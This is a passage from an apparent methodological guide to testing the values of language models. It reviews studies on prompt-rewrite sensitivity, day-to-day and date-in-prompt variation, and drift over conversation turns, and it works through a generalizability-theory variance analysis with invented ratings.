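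The researchers rewrote each scenario five times without changing the morally relevant facts or numbers. They combined each rewrite with five levels of one quantity, such as the damage from the leak, which rises from a contained breach to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a nearby school. Each model answered each of the resulting 25 versions 100 times at temperature 0.7. Another 50 versions added information that settled the dilemma one way or the other, such as a manager's permission to intervene, and each model answered each of these 20 times. The total was 3,500 trials per model and scenario.

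To compute their stability score, they take the variance between the five rewrites at each level, subtract noise, and average the result over the levels. They then divide by 0.30, the largest variance possible with five rewrites, take the square root, and subtract it from 1. If the rates under different rewrites have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, the score is 0.80.

Their monotonicity score measures how consistently the answers move in one direction as the stakes rise. It is the net change from the lowest level to the highest, divided by the sum of the movements between successive levels, with a correction for noise. If a model intervenes in 20, 40, 60, 50 and 80 per cent of trials as the damage grows, the net change is 60 points and the total movement is 80, so the score before correction is 0.75.

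The rewrites made an enormous difference. At one level of one scenario, a model's rate of taking the action differed by 99 points between two rewrites, and eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points somewhere. Noise can't account for this, since a rate from 100 answers has a standard error of at most 5 points. (These are the largest gaps the researchers found, so a typical gap is smaller.)

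Yet the models responded to the stakes in a fairly orderly way. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scored below 0.9 for monotonicity. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96 per cent of trials when the extra cost was trivial, and in 2 per cent when it equalled half the customer's pension. GPT-5.4 recommended it less often as the price rose, but more often again at the highest price. A high monotonicity score doesn't prove that a model is sensitive to the stakes, however, because a model that never changes its answer also scores 1.

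The versions with a settled dilemma help to distinguish a firm preference from inattention. In the financial scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a strong preference for disclosing the data policy and did so nearly every time, at every level. It applied this preference too widely, often still disclosing the policy after the legal team had reported errors in the internal documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. It picked the right action in about 72 per cent of the settled cases. GPT-5.4 had a weak preference and wavered in the open versions, but it followed clear information and got all the settled cases right.

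Some differences between models remained despite all of this. Kimi K2.6 held back the details of the data policy in 85 to 90 per cent of trials, so it and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were at least 85 percentage points apart on average over the five rewrites. This is strong evidence that the two models treat that request differently, but weak evidence that Claude values openness more in general, because the request appears in only one scenario.

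The main doubt about the design is whether the rewrites left everything relevant unchanged. The paper describes no check by independent readers. A full rewrite can make an engineer sound more urgent or an instruction more binding, and a model that responds to such a change is reacting to more than surface form. Kilov and colleagues took more care. Two experts reviewed 30 of their altered cases and almost entirely agreed that the added details were irrelevant.

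Their results are also more reassuring. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each case, with and without irrelevant additions such as a short emotional story or an old chat, and scored how similar the two lists were in meaning. Each model's average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, whereas lists for unrelated cases scored 0.57 to 0.69. The additions often changed the number of features listed, but apparently not the substance of the lists.

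The two studies are compatible because one measured which considerations models list and the other measured what they choose. A model may list the danger of infection and the loss of liberty every time and still weigh them differently when the wording changes. Similarity of lists is also a lenient measure. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could score perfectly by producing the same generic list for a case, whatever details were added to it. Choices matter more for a value test, and there is strong evidence of artifacts in them.

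### Do models react to context as people do?

Human judgments give another point of comparison. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Adrian Sauter and Mona Schirmer took 302 dilemmas in which following a moral rule would prevent a good outcome, and varied the context of each in up to three ways. In one dilemma, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang holding them. One version adds that his death could prevent further crimes, another describes the hostages' screams, and a third makes the hostages your family. Twenty-two models answered every version 60 times, in three question formats and with both orders of the options.

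Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 points. The researchers also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of a dilemma. People moved in the same direction, by 8 points when the text spelled out the benefits, 11 when it described suffering and 12 when it involved someone close. The order was reversed for the models, whose average shift was largest for benefits and smallest for close relationships.

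The ranking of the three human shifts is uncertain because their 95 per cent intervals (4 to 13, 4 to 18 and 5 to 19 points) overlap heavily. The instructions also told people to follow their first intuition, which may have favoured emotion and family ties over calculation.

The researchers also conclude that a model can agree with people about the original dilemmas without reacting to context as people do. They correlated each model's shifts with the human shifts across the 20 dilemmas, and most correlations were low. But only about 33 people answered each version of a dilemma, so the human shift in a single dilemma has a standard error of about 12 points, as large as the average shift. That much noise would keep the correlations low even if a model reacted much as people do.

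A more serious gap, which Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge, is that they did not add irrelevant sentences to the same dilemmas as a control. Part of the shift could therefore come from adding any text at all. Two details count against this explanation. The family version also moved the models, though it replaces only a few words and adds hardly any length. And if additions merely made the answers more random, rates would move towards 50 per cent, and a model already at 50 per cent would not shift. According to the paper's fitted lines, a model that broke the rule half the time would still have shifted by about 5 to 10 points.

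Sauter and Schirmer also distinguish reversals of a clear preference from reversals of a near-tie. They compare how often the added context reverses a model's preferred action with the share of dilemmas in which the model started within 10 points of an even split. Models with many near-ties tend to have many reversals, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 had few near-ties and still reversed often, which suggests that the context also changed clear preferences.

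The tester has to declare in advance which features of a scenario should matter for the value being measured, because comparing an AI's reactions with people's doesn't show which reactions are proper. For example, many people would break a rule for their own family, but many moral philosophers think they shouldn't. A choice about the number of lives at risk is easier to defend than one about family ties.

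In the quarantine scenario at the start of this section, A's 40-point lead was an artifact if it disappears when the tester rewrites the order in other words. If the lead survives the rewrites, changes with the danger of the disease and reappears in other medical scenarios from the held-out half, A and B differ about medicine. The tester should then report that difference separately, because its effect on an overall average would depend on how many medical scenarios the test contained.

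## Measuring change from session to session

A tester can measure noise, form effects and scenario effects in one afternoon, but needs new sessions to find out whether the scores would be the same next week, on another company's servers or twenty messages into a conversation.

### Three kinds of new session

The word "session" covers three different situations, and only an update changes the system under test.

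| New session | What stays the same | What may change | What a shift in the score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| New day or host, fresh context | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the prompt | Server load, hardware, serving software | The same system under other conditions |
| Updated model or system prompt | The product's name | The weights or the standing instructions | A different system |
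| Conversation with a different history | Weights, system prompt and test item | The earlier messages | The same system with other input |

If a provider updates a model between two runs, the tester should treat the two versions as separate models, because an average of the runs would describe neither. Updates are easy to miss. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) explains that an undated model name is only a pointer, which the provider can move to a newer version. A dated name fixes the weights but not the servers and software around them, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that changes to these can cause "minor differences in observable behavior".

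The current date is a borderline case. Some providers add it to the system prompt without telling the user, so the prompt changes every day. The date is one more condition to average over if the claim is about a product as people use it, but a new date is a small change to the system if the claim is about a model under one exact prompt.

### A procedure for repeated sessions

1. Choose anchor items, a set of scenarios that every session repeats word for word, so that a change of scenarios can't pass for a change of session.
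2. Spread the sessions over different weekdays and hours. A test that always runs at ten in the morning may always meet the same server load.
3. Test all the models in every time window, alternating between them.
4. Run at least two windows a day, some hours apart. The differences between them are the baseline for judging a change from one day to another.
5. Save the date, time, host and settings with every answer, along with the version named in the provider's response and the system prompt, if it is visible.

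In this invented example, two models answer 40 anchor items 25 times each in four windows. The figures are the percentages of answers for security.

| | Monday 10:00 | Monday 16:00 | Thursday 10:00 | Thursday 16:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 | 76 | 66 | 68 |
| Model B | 60 | 62 | 55 | 57 |
| Gap | 12 | 14 | 11 | 11 |

Model A's average falls from 74 on Monday to 67 on Thursday. Its two windows on the same day differ by only 4 and 2 points, so a drop of 7 is larger than expected from the baseline. Noise is also too small to explain it. With a within-item variance of 0.16, the difference between two daily averages of 2,000 answers has a standard error of 1.3 points. But model B falls by 5 points over the same days, and the gap between the models narrows only from 13 to 11, so most of the session effect is common to both.

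A tester who ran A on Monday and B on Thursday would report a gap of 74 − 56 = 18 points. If the days were swapped, the gap would be 67 − 61 = 6. Each gap combines the difference between the models with the difference between the days, and the tester cannot separate the two, however many answers they collect. Asking both models in the same windows removes the shared part of the session effect from the gap. The part that affects only one model, the model-by-session interaction, shrinks only when the tester averages over more sessions.

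Some apparent session effects come from the tester's own software. Zhu and Zhang had to discard and repeat one day of testing because two copies of their program were writing to the same folder. One window received 285 requests instead of 100, and 21 items had conflicting answers. They kept the spoiled data in a separate archive.

Logs can show that a system changed, but they can't prove that it stayed the same. Some providers return a "fingerprint", a code for the server configuration behind an answer. Zhu and Zhang received 19 different fingerprints from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in one day of testing. Pairs of answers with the same fingerprint matched 85 per cent of the time, no more often than pairs with different fingerprints (88 per cent). DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, yet repeated answers matched only 88 per cent of the time. Mistral and Alibaba returned no fingerprints. The anchor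 items are therefore a better way to detect changes. A shift in their results that appears one day and stays suggests an update, while one that comes and goes suggests a change in conditions.

### What changes from day to day

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one version of GPT-4o the same physics problem for almost three months. Zhu and Zhang sent the same set of requests to a model several times a day. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, changed only the date in the system prompt. None of the three studies measured values.

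| | Tschisgale and Wulff | Zhu and Zhang | Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One physics problem | Ranking ten solutions to an arithmetic problem | Knowledge, mathematics, programming, translation |
| Model | A dated version of GPT-4o | A dated version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus, later three others as well | Nine open models |
| Repetition | Ten answers every three hours for 88 days | 100 fixed requests, five times a day, for two days and later for five | The same questions under every date of 2024 |
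| Measure | Average score from 0 to 1 | Share of rankings that come back identical | Share of correct answers, or translation quality |
| Main result | Cycles with a total swing of 0.139 | Agreement 0.005 lower between days than within a day, in both rounds | Best and worst dates 2.5 points apart on multiple-choice tests and 7.8 in mathematics |

GPT-4o's physics scores showed no long-term trend, but Tschisgale and Wulff found six cycles, with periods from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days. Together these accounted for 20.3 per cent of the variance in the three-hourly averages. Most of the other 80 per cent is probably noise. Scores for single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so an average of ten would vary by about 0.08 even if the model and its servers never changed. The cycles may be somewhat smaller than reported, because the researchers used the same data to choose the periods and measure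 the cycles' size.

Oddly, the analysis found no cycle of exactly 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute this to a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends. When a weekly cycle changes the strength of a daily one, the frequencies combine, and the analysis should show periods of 21 and 28 hours instead. They observed 21.0 and 30.9, so the first prediction fits well and the second only roughly. They suspect that server load causes the daily rhythm, since a busy provider might shorten prompts or send requests to a compressed version of the model. The scores alone can't show whether OpenAI did so.

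Zhu and Zhang's work shows why a same-day baseline matters. They had planned to use a language model as a judge if 99 per cent of its rankings stayed the same when they repeated the requests the next day. Only 78 per cent did, which could be mistaken for a large overnight change without a same-day baseline. They then repeated the requests within a day as well, and the median agreement was 80.5 per cent between windows on the same day and 80.0 per cent between windows on different days. The rankings were already unstable within an afternoon, and waiting a day added no measurable instability. Three models from other companies showed the same pattern, with same-day agreement between 74 and 88 per cent and no measurable drop between days.

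A second round, on five days in August 2026, gave 81.5 per cent agreement within days and 81.0 between them. This time, however, noise varied from day to day. Same-day agreement was 78 per cent on the second day and between 80 and 82.5 on the others. Under a rule the researchers had set beforehand, that spread was large enough to count the second day as an outlier, although it was only two points below the next-lowest day. They could not have identified the problem from their logs.

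These results seem to contradict the cycles in GPT-4o, but agreement between answers is a blunt way to detect a shift in their average. Suppose a model chooses security with probability 0.8 in every scenario on Monday and 0.7 on Thursday. Two answers to the same scenario match with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 on Monday

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 on Thursday

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 between the days

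For yes-or-no answers, the drop in agreement between days is the square of the shift in the model's choices, so a shift of 10 points lowers agreement by only 0.01 from the within-day average of 0.63. Zhu and Zhang decided in advance to treat any drop under 0.03 as no change between days, and a value test judged by that rule could miss a shift of up to 17 points. Their finding therefore rules out large overnight changes in the rankings, but not cycles like those in GPT-4o. For a value test, it is better to compare the average scores directly, as in the example of models A and B.

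A change of host can also affect how noisy the answers are. Zhu and Zhang ran an open model on their own server, with software designed to give the same result whatever the batch size. Excluding malformed replies, repeated rankings matched 98.7 per cent of the time when the server was otherwise idle, but only 89.3 per cent when it was handling eight other streams of requests. They didn't run the same model at several companies, so the differences among their four providers may come from the models or the hosts. To measure a host effect on values, a tester would give the same anchor items to the same open weights at two or more hosts, in the same windows.

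### The date in the system prompt

The ranges that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report can make the effect of the date look larger than it usually is, because each compares the best date of a year with the worst. If scores follow a normal distribution, the highest and lowest of about 365 lie nearly six standard deviations apart. The average range of 2.5 points on multiple-choice tests would then correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. In relative terms, changing the date moved the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, about as much as shuffling the answer options.

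The effect still harms comparisons because it differs from model to model. A date that raised one model's score above its yearly average did the same for a second model 51 per cent of the time, which is what chance would produce. Testing two models on the same date therefore doesn't cancel the effect. From one day to the next, the order of models with similar scores could change, and in one case GPT-OSS 120B overtook Qwen3-Next at the top of a ranking.

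Llama 3.1 8B was more sensitive to the date when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. As with rounding differences, one changed word early in the reasoning can alter everything after it. A value test that asks for a letter may be less affected by the date than one that asks for an argument first, although the answer could still change when the choice between security and freedom is close.

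Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for a week in December 2025. This model receives the date even when the user leaves the system prompt empty. They ran three tests twice a day. Each test's two scores always matched within a day, but one test's score varied by up to 4 points over the week. This is convincing evidence that the variation came from differences between days rather than between runs. The cause is less certain than in the open models, where they could change the date and nothing else. With GPT-5.1, an overnight change to OpenAI's servers would have produced the same pattern.

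They recommend removing the date from the prompt, or else fixing and reporting it. Fixing the date makes a result easier to reproduce, but each model's score then includes its reaction to that particular date. Testers who control the prompt can get a more accurate result by averaging over several dates. Those who don't can spread the test over several days, which has the same effect.

We don't know how far any of these figures apply to security and freedom. Lee's retests were about values, but they had no same-day baseline, so noise might explain all of the changed choices or very few of them.

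### Rank order and profile

A different conversation history is a larger change than a different day, and there is evidence about how it affects values. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) borrowed two measures of stability from personality psychology. Rank-order stability is the correlation between the ranking of individuals on one value in one situation and their ranking on it in another. Ipsative stability, or profile stability, is the correlation between one individual's rankings of values in the two situations.

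The two measures can give completely different results. In this invented example, three models rate three values on a scale from 1 to 6, once after a conversation about chess and again after one about a burglary.

| | Security, chess | Freedom, chess | Tradition, chess | Security, burglary | Freedom, burglary | Tradition, burglary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.6 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
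| Model B | 4.3 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Model C | 4.0 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 2.7 |

Every model puts freedom first, security second and tradition last after both conversations, so profile stability is perfect. But the order of the models on security reverses from A, B, C to C, B, A, so rank-order stability is −1. The claim that model A puts freedom above security needs a stable profile, while the claim that A favours security more than B needs a stable rank order. A stable profile can't support the second claim, because models with roughly the same priorities will have stable profiles whether or not the differences between them last.

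Kovač and colleagues tested 21 models with the 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. Each model first exchanged a few messages with a copy of itself that played the user. The conversation was about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess, none of which should affect anyone's values. The researchers then asked each item separately, as the next message in that conversation, so that no answer could influence another.

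Without a role to play, the most stable model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct from the French company Mistral, had a profile stability of 0.84 between conversations on different subjects. The version of Llama 2 70B that Meta had not trained for chat scored only 0.17. To measure rank order, the researchers had each model play 60 characters from Tolkien's books and ranked the characters by how strongly they expressed each value. Mixtral was again the most stable, but its rank-order stability was only 0.43. This fell to about 0.16 as the conversation before the questionnaire grew from 3 messages to 43, while profile stability hardly changed.

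The characters' order became unstable because they drifted towards a similar profile as the conversations lengthened, which left only small differences between them. Something similar could happen to different models if a long conversation drew them all towards the same priorities. The study doesn't show this, because it compared characters played by the same model. The models also date from 2023 and early 2024, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the distinction between the two kinds of stability is still useful.

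### A questionnaire as its own history

A tester may unintentionally create a history by asking all the items in one conversation. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave models all 57 items of a longer Schwartz questionnaire together to test whether the answers within one conversation fitted together as one person's would. This practice has a drawback for comparing models, because earlier answers can influence later ones.

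Tosato, Helbling and colleagues measured this influence in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They gave open models two personality questionnaires with five-point scales, repeating each with up to 250 question orders and 100 paraphrases. To isolate the effect of history, they asked paraphrased questions both with and without the earlier questions and answers in view.

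Conversation history made the answers more variable in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion weights and less variable in the four larger ones. Large models may base later answers on earlier ones, though four models is a small sample. If so, the lower variability has a drawback for testers, because answers that depend on one another carry less information than the same number of independent answers. Even models with more than 400 billion weights had standard deviations above 0.3 points on individual questions. These questionnaires measure traits such as extraversion, not values, but testers can use a fresh context for every item in both cases to remedy the problem.

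### Drift over the turns of a conversation

People often ask an assistant about a difficult choice late in a long conversation, so a tester may want to know whether its values have changed by then. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) followed three open models through ten-turn conversations, where a turn is one user message and one reply. Five of the scenarios set Self-Direction against Security, and five set Universalism against Power. Another model played the user, starting each scenario with a fixed first message, and the researchers ran every conversation five times.

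They used a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates how strongly each of Schwartz's ten values is present from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) rather than from the text of its replies. The score is the estimate for one value minus the estimate for the opposing value, each in standard deviations of the probe's training texts. All three models favoured Self-Direction over Security on average. The table shows how much that preference changed between the first turn and the tenth.

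| User's behaviour | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to favour either value | −0.87 | +0.33 | +0.50 |
| Presses for Self-Direction | −0.70 | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| Presses for Security | −1.18 | +0.09 | +0.03 |

With no pressure from the user, Qwen's preference for freedom weakened and the two Llama models' preference for it grew. If the scores are comparable, the gap between Qwen and the larger Llama model changed by 1.37 over ten turns. A one-question test would measure only the first turn, when Qwen's preference was strongest. Pressure for security moved all three models in the expected direction, by 0.24 to 0.47 compared with no pressure.

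A system prompt didn't reliably keep a model's value scores stable during a conversation. In one condition, the researchers instructed Qwen to favour Self-Direction while the user pressed for Security. Its score was 2.10 at the first turn, fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the second, and stayed there. When the system prompt and the user promoted opposing values, the value that the model favoured by default scored higher on average in 39 of 48 comparisons, whether the system prompt or the user promoted it.

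These figures have several limitations. Liscio and colleagues didn't check the probe against human judgments of the conversations, and its scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.66 with the value labels on test texts. They trained a separate probe for each model, so a unit of the score may not mean the same thing in Qwen as in Llama. The simulated user also reacted to each reply, so the three models' conversations soon diverged, and part of the difference between the models at the tenth turn may come from what the user had said by then.

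In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied a broader change, persona drift, in which a model gradually leaves its usual role as a helpful assistant. They had three open models play hundreds of characters and found a direction in the activations that separates the default assistant from the other characters. They then tracked each model's position along this direction in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the default when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI.

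A model's position depended more on the most recent user message than on where the model had been before. Lu and colleagues could use that message alone to predict between 53 and 77 per cent of the variance in the model's position at the next reply, but only 10 per cent of the variance in how far it had just moved. In a value test, the most recent message is the test item, and a short question with two options is much like the bounded tasks that kept the models in their usual role. A multiple-choice item at the end of an emotional conversation might therefore return the model to its default and hide the drift the tester wants to measure. Position along this axis isn't a value score, so this idea needs a direct test. A tester could present the same conflict between security and freedom twice, once as a formal item and once as a natural next message from the user.

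To compare models after a conversation, the tester can write a set of conversations in advance and give every model the same transcripts before the anchor items. A second set on the same subjects supplies the baseline, as same-day repeats do when comparing days. With fixed transcripts, however, each model has to continue from replies it didn't write and might never have given. Live conversations are more natural, but they give each model a different history. If a gap between models appears with both methods, it is unlikely to be caused by either one.

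## Estimating how much each source contributes

If every model answers every scenario in every session, a tester can estimate all the variance components from one set of answers. Such a study is called a G study in generalizability theory. In the following example with invented data, six models read 40 scenarios in which a public authority could protect people by restricting a freedom. They rate their support for the restriction from 0 to 100, with a fresh context for every scenario, and take the whole test in five sessions on different days. This gives one rating for each combination of model, scenario and session (a cell), or 6 × 40 × 5 = 1,200 ratings. A model's value score for security is the mean of its 200 ratings.

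| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for security | 67 | 63 | 61 | 58 | 56 | 55 | 60 |

The squared deviations from the mean of 60 add up to 104, so the variance of the six scores is 104 ÷ 5 = 20.8. Part of this variance comes from real differences between the models. The rest is error, since other scenarios or other days would have given somewhat different scores.

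### Mean squares

A mean square measures how much the ratings vary with one source. For models, it is the variance of the six scores multiplied by the number of ratings averaged into each score, or 20.8 × 200 = 4,160. The multiplication makes the sources comparable. Averaging 200 ratings divides the noise variance by 200, and multiplying by 200 restores it, so all the mean squares would be about equal if the ratings were pure noise.

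To estimate an interaction, the tester subtracts the effects of the separate sources from the averages, then measures the spread of what remains. The residual is what is left of the individual ratings after the tester subtracts all the other effects.

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | 4,160 |
| Scenario | 39 | 3,800 |
| Session | 4 | 600 |
| Model-by-scenario | 195 | 800 |
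| Model-by-session | 20 | 360 |
| Scenario-by-session | 156 | 200 |
| Residual | 780 | 200 |

The degrees of freedom of a mean square are the number of independent comparisons it is based on. With six models, the mean square for models has only five degrees of freedom, however many ratings each model gives.

### Solving for the components

A mean square usually mixes several sources. In this example, a model's score contains its real lean towards security, the average of its 40 model-by-scenario terms, the average of its five model-by-session terms, and the average of its 200 residual terms. Scenario and session effects are the same for every model, so they don't spread the scores. Writing σ² for a variance component and e for the residual, the six scores should have a variance of about

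σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₛ ÷ 40 + σ²ₘₜ ÷ 5 + σ²ₑ ÷ 200

Multiplying this by 200 gives the expected mean square for models, which is the average the mean square would have if the tester repeated the study many times with new models, scenarios and sessions. The same reasoning gives the other expected mean squares.

| Source | Expected mean square |
|---|---|
| Model | σ²ₑ + 5σ²ₘₛ + 40σ²ₘₜ + 200σ²ₘ |
| Scenario | σ²ₑ + 5σ²ₘₛ + 6σ²ₛₜ + 30σ²ₛ |
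| Session | σ²ₑ + 40σ²ₘₜ + 6σ²ₛₜ + 240σ²ₜ |
| Model-by-scenario | σ²ₑ + 5σ²ₘₛ |
| Model-by-session | σ²ₑ + 40σ²ₘₜ |
| Scenario-by-session | σ²ₑ + 6σ²ₛₜ |
| Residual | σ²ₑ |

Each multiplier is the number of ratings that share one value of the term. For example, a model gives 200 ratings, but only five of them are about the same scenario.

The usual way to estimate the components is to set each observed mean square equal to its expected value and solve the equations. Starting from the residual and working upwards is easiest. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) writes out this method for a design with one facet.

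| Component | Calculation | Estimate | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 200 | 200 | 45.4% |
| Scenario-by-session | (200 − 200) ÷ 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Model-by-session | (360 − 200) ÷ 40 | 4 | 0.9% |
| Model-by-scenario | (800 − 200) ÷ 5 | 120 | 27.2% |
| Session | (600 − 360 − 200 + 200) ÷ 240 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Scenario | (3,800 − 800 − 200 + 200) ÷ 30 | 100 | 22.7% |
| Model | (4,160 − 800 − 360 + 200) ÷ 200 | 16 | 3.6% |

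In the last three rows, subtracting two mean squares removes the residual twice, so the calculation adds it back once.

The components sum to 441, the variance of a single rating. Real differences between the models account for only 16 of this, or 3.6 per cent, so one rating is almost no help in identifying the model that gave it. The share was similarly low in Anand's study of judged answers, where differences between systems made up 4.1 to 4.5 per cent of the variance on two of the four sets of questions.

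A source that accounts for a small share of the variance of single ratings can still add substantially to the error variance of the scores. The residual component (200) is 50 times as large as the model-by-session component (4). But each score averages over 200 residual terms and only five sessions, so the residual adds 200 ÷ 200 = 1.0 to the error variance of a score and the model-by-session interaction adds 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8.

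### What the residual contains

With one rating per cell, the residual combines noise and the three-way interaction between model, scenario and session. As in any single-run design, only repeated ratings of the same cell can separate the two. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, crossed 300 writers with two tasks, six text encoders and four scoring methods. It estimated 15 components from 14,400 scores, but couldn't separate the four-way interaction from error because each cell had only one score.

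To split the residual, the tester repeats the prompts within each session. Suppose two ratings per cell give a variance of 150 within cells, which is the noise. The mean square for the three-way interaction should then be 150 + 2σ²ₘₛₜ. If it is 250, the interaction has a component of (250 − 150) ÷ 2 = 50, and the residual of 200 consists of 150 for noise and 50 for the interaction. The split doesn't affect the reliability of a test with one rating per cell, but it helps the tester decide whether to add repeats, which reduce only the noise.

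Each repeat must be a newly generated answer. In Anand's first attempt, the service that passed on the requests returned a stored copy of the earlier answer for 99.8 per cent of the repeats, so the noise appeared to be zero. If this happened here, the variance within cells would be 0, the three-way mean square would be 400, and the estimated variance from the interaction would be the whole 200.

### G and Φ

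The generalizability coefficient G, for comparing models, and the dependability index Φ, for reading a score as a level, differ in what they count as error. Relative error, which G uses, consists of the terms that can change one model's position among the others:

relative error = 120 ÷ 40 + 4 ÷ 5 + 200 ÷ 200 = 3 + 0.8 + 1 = 4.8

Absolute error, which Φ uses, adds the scenario and session terms, because a collection of scenarios with unusually serious threats would raise every model's score:

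absolute error = 4.8 + 100 ÷ 40 + 1 ÷ 5 + 0 ÷ 200 = 7.5

Each coefficient divides the model component by the model component plus its error:

G = 16 ÷ (16 + 4.8) = 0.77

Φ = 16 ÷ (16 + 7.5) = 0.68

The denominator of G is 20.8, the observed variance of the six scores. Real differences therefore account for 77 per cent of the spread between the models' scores, but only 3.6 per cent of the variance in single ratings. G is also roughly the correlation we would expect between these scores and those from a new test of the same size, with 40 other scenarios and five other sessions. Φ can't be higher than G, because absolute error includes everything in relative error.

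Brennan advises reporting the error variances along with the coefficients. The square roots of these variances are standard errors in the units of the scale. Here, the standard error is 2.2 points when scores are compared with each other and 2.7 points when a score is interpreted on its own. These are easier to interpret than the coefficients of 0.77 and 0.68.

### What a single session hides

Suppose the tester had run only one session. Each model would give 40 ratings, and the analysis would have no terms for sessions. The model-by-session effects would still be in the data, but each model would have only one, the same in all its ratings. The analysis would therefore count their variance as part of the model component, making it 16 + 4 = 20. The error would be (120 + 200) ÷ 40 = 8, and the study would report

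20 ÷ (20 + 8) = 0.71

Cronbach's alpha, the most widely used reliability coefficient, would give the same figure. But for a claim that covers other days, the model-by-session variance belongs with the error:

16 ÷ (16 + 4 + 8) = 0.57

NCME shows how traditional reliability coefficients differ in which variance is treated as real differences. For a test with 40 scenarios and one session, its formulas give three different reliability values from the same variance components.

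| Check | Counted as real | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency between scenarios in one session | Model, model-by-session | 20 ÷ 28 = 0.71 |
| Same scenarios in a second session (test-retest) | Model, model-by-scenario | 19 ÷ 28 = 0.68 |
| New scenarios in a second session | Model | 16 ÷ 28 = 0.57 |

The three figures almost always come in this order. The first is the easiest to obtain, but only the last supports a claim about security and freedom in general.

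More data of the same kind doesn't correct the mistake. With 400 scenarios in one session, the study would report a reliability of 0.96, but the reliability across sessions would be 0.77. *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects* (Brennan, 2017) describes the same error in essay tests. A testing company may cite many analyses with high correlations, each based on a single essay topic. Each analysis treats the writers' reactions to its topic as real ability, so averaging the analyses doesn't remove the error. Brennan suggests an auxiliary study, which can be smaller than the main one, with at least two conditions of the missing facet. A tester with a large single-session study could rerun some of the scenarios on several other days, estimate the model-by-session component from them, and add it to the error.

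### Negative estimates

An estimate of a variance can be negative, even though a true variance can't, because it is calculated by subtracting one uncertain mean square from another. If the scenario-by-session mean square had been 182 instead of 200, its estimated component would have been (182 − 200) ÷ 6 = −3. For a component whose true value is zero, about half of all studies would give a negative estimate. With this example's degrees of freedom and roughly normal data, that estimate has a standard error of about 4, so −3 would not be unusual.

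Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* did so before computing its coefficients. AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026), a program for analysing AI test results, does so automatically. This makes the estimated components slightly too large on average, because it removes the errors below zero and keeps those above. The tester should therefore also report the original estimate. An estimate several standard errors below zero suggests a fault in the data or the equation.

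A negative estimate matters most when it is for the model component. If the mean square for models had been 900, the component would have been (900 − 800 − 360 + 200) ÷ 200 = −0.3, and replacing it with zero would make G zero. This would mean that the models' scores differed no more than the estimated error alone would predict, but it wouldn't prove that the models were identical.

### Missing answers

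The equations above require every cell to hold the same number of answers. In practice, models refuse some questions or give replies that a program can't read. Averaging the remaining answers can distort the comparison. Suppose model F refuses ten of the 40 scenarios, and all the models tend to rate those ten scenarios 12 points above the general average. The other 30 then average 4 points below it, so F's score drops from 55 to about 51 without any change in its values.

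Deleting those ten scenarios for every model restores the balance but narrows the test's range. AIMS Foundations' program stops with an error if any cell, meaning a pair of model and scenario, has no answers. It accepts unequal numbers of repeats and replaces them with their harmonic mean, because the noise in a cell's average depends on one divided by the number of repeats. If half the cells have five repeats and half have one, the harmonic mean is 1.67, while the ordinary mean is 3.

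A linear mixed model can use all the answers that exist. It is the same equation for a single answer, but a program searches for the variances that best explain the data instead of solving for them from mean squares. The usual criterion is restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which allows for the fact that the overall mean is also an estimate. In the statistical language R, the function lmer needs one line for this example:

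rating ~ 1 + (1|model) + (1|scenario) + (1|session) + (1|model:scenario) + (1|model:session) + (1|scenario:session)

Each bracketed term specifies one variance component, and the program adds the residual automatically. With complete data and no negative estimates, the results match those calculated from the mean squares.

The tester also has to choose which sources to treat as random effects. Messing uses the same function but treats the AI model as a fixed effect. To calculate G, the tester must treat it as random, because the variance between AI models is G's numerator.

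Even a mixed model gives misleading results if, given the answers the tester does have, the chance that an answer is missing still depends on what it would have been. For example, an AI that refuses to rate the restrictions it opposes would get too high a score for security.

### Yes-or-no answers

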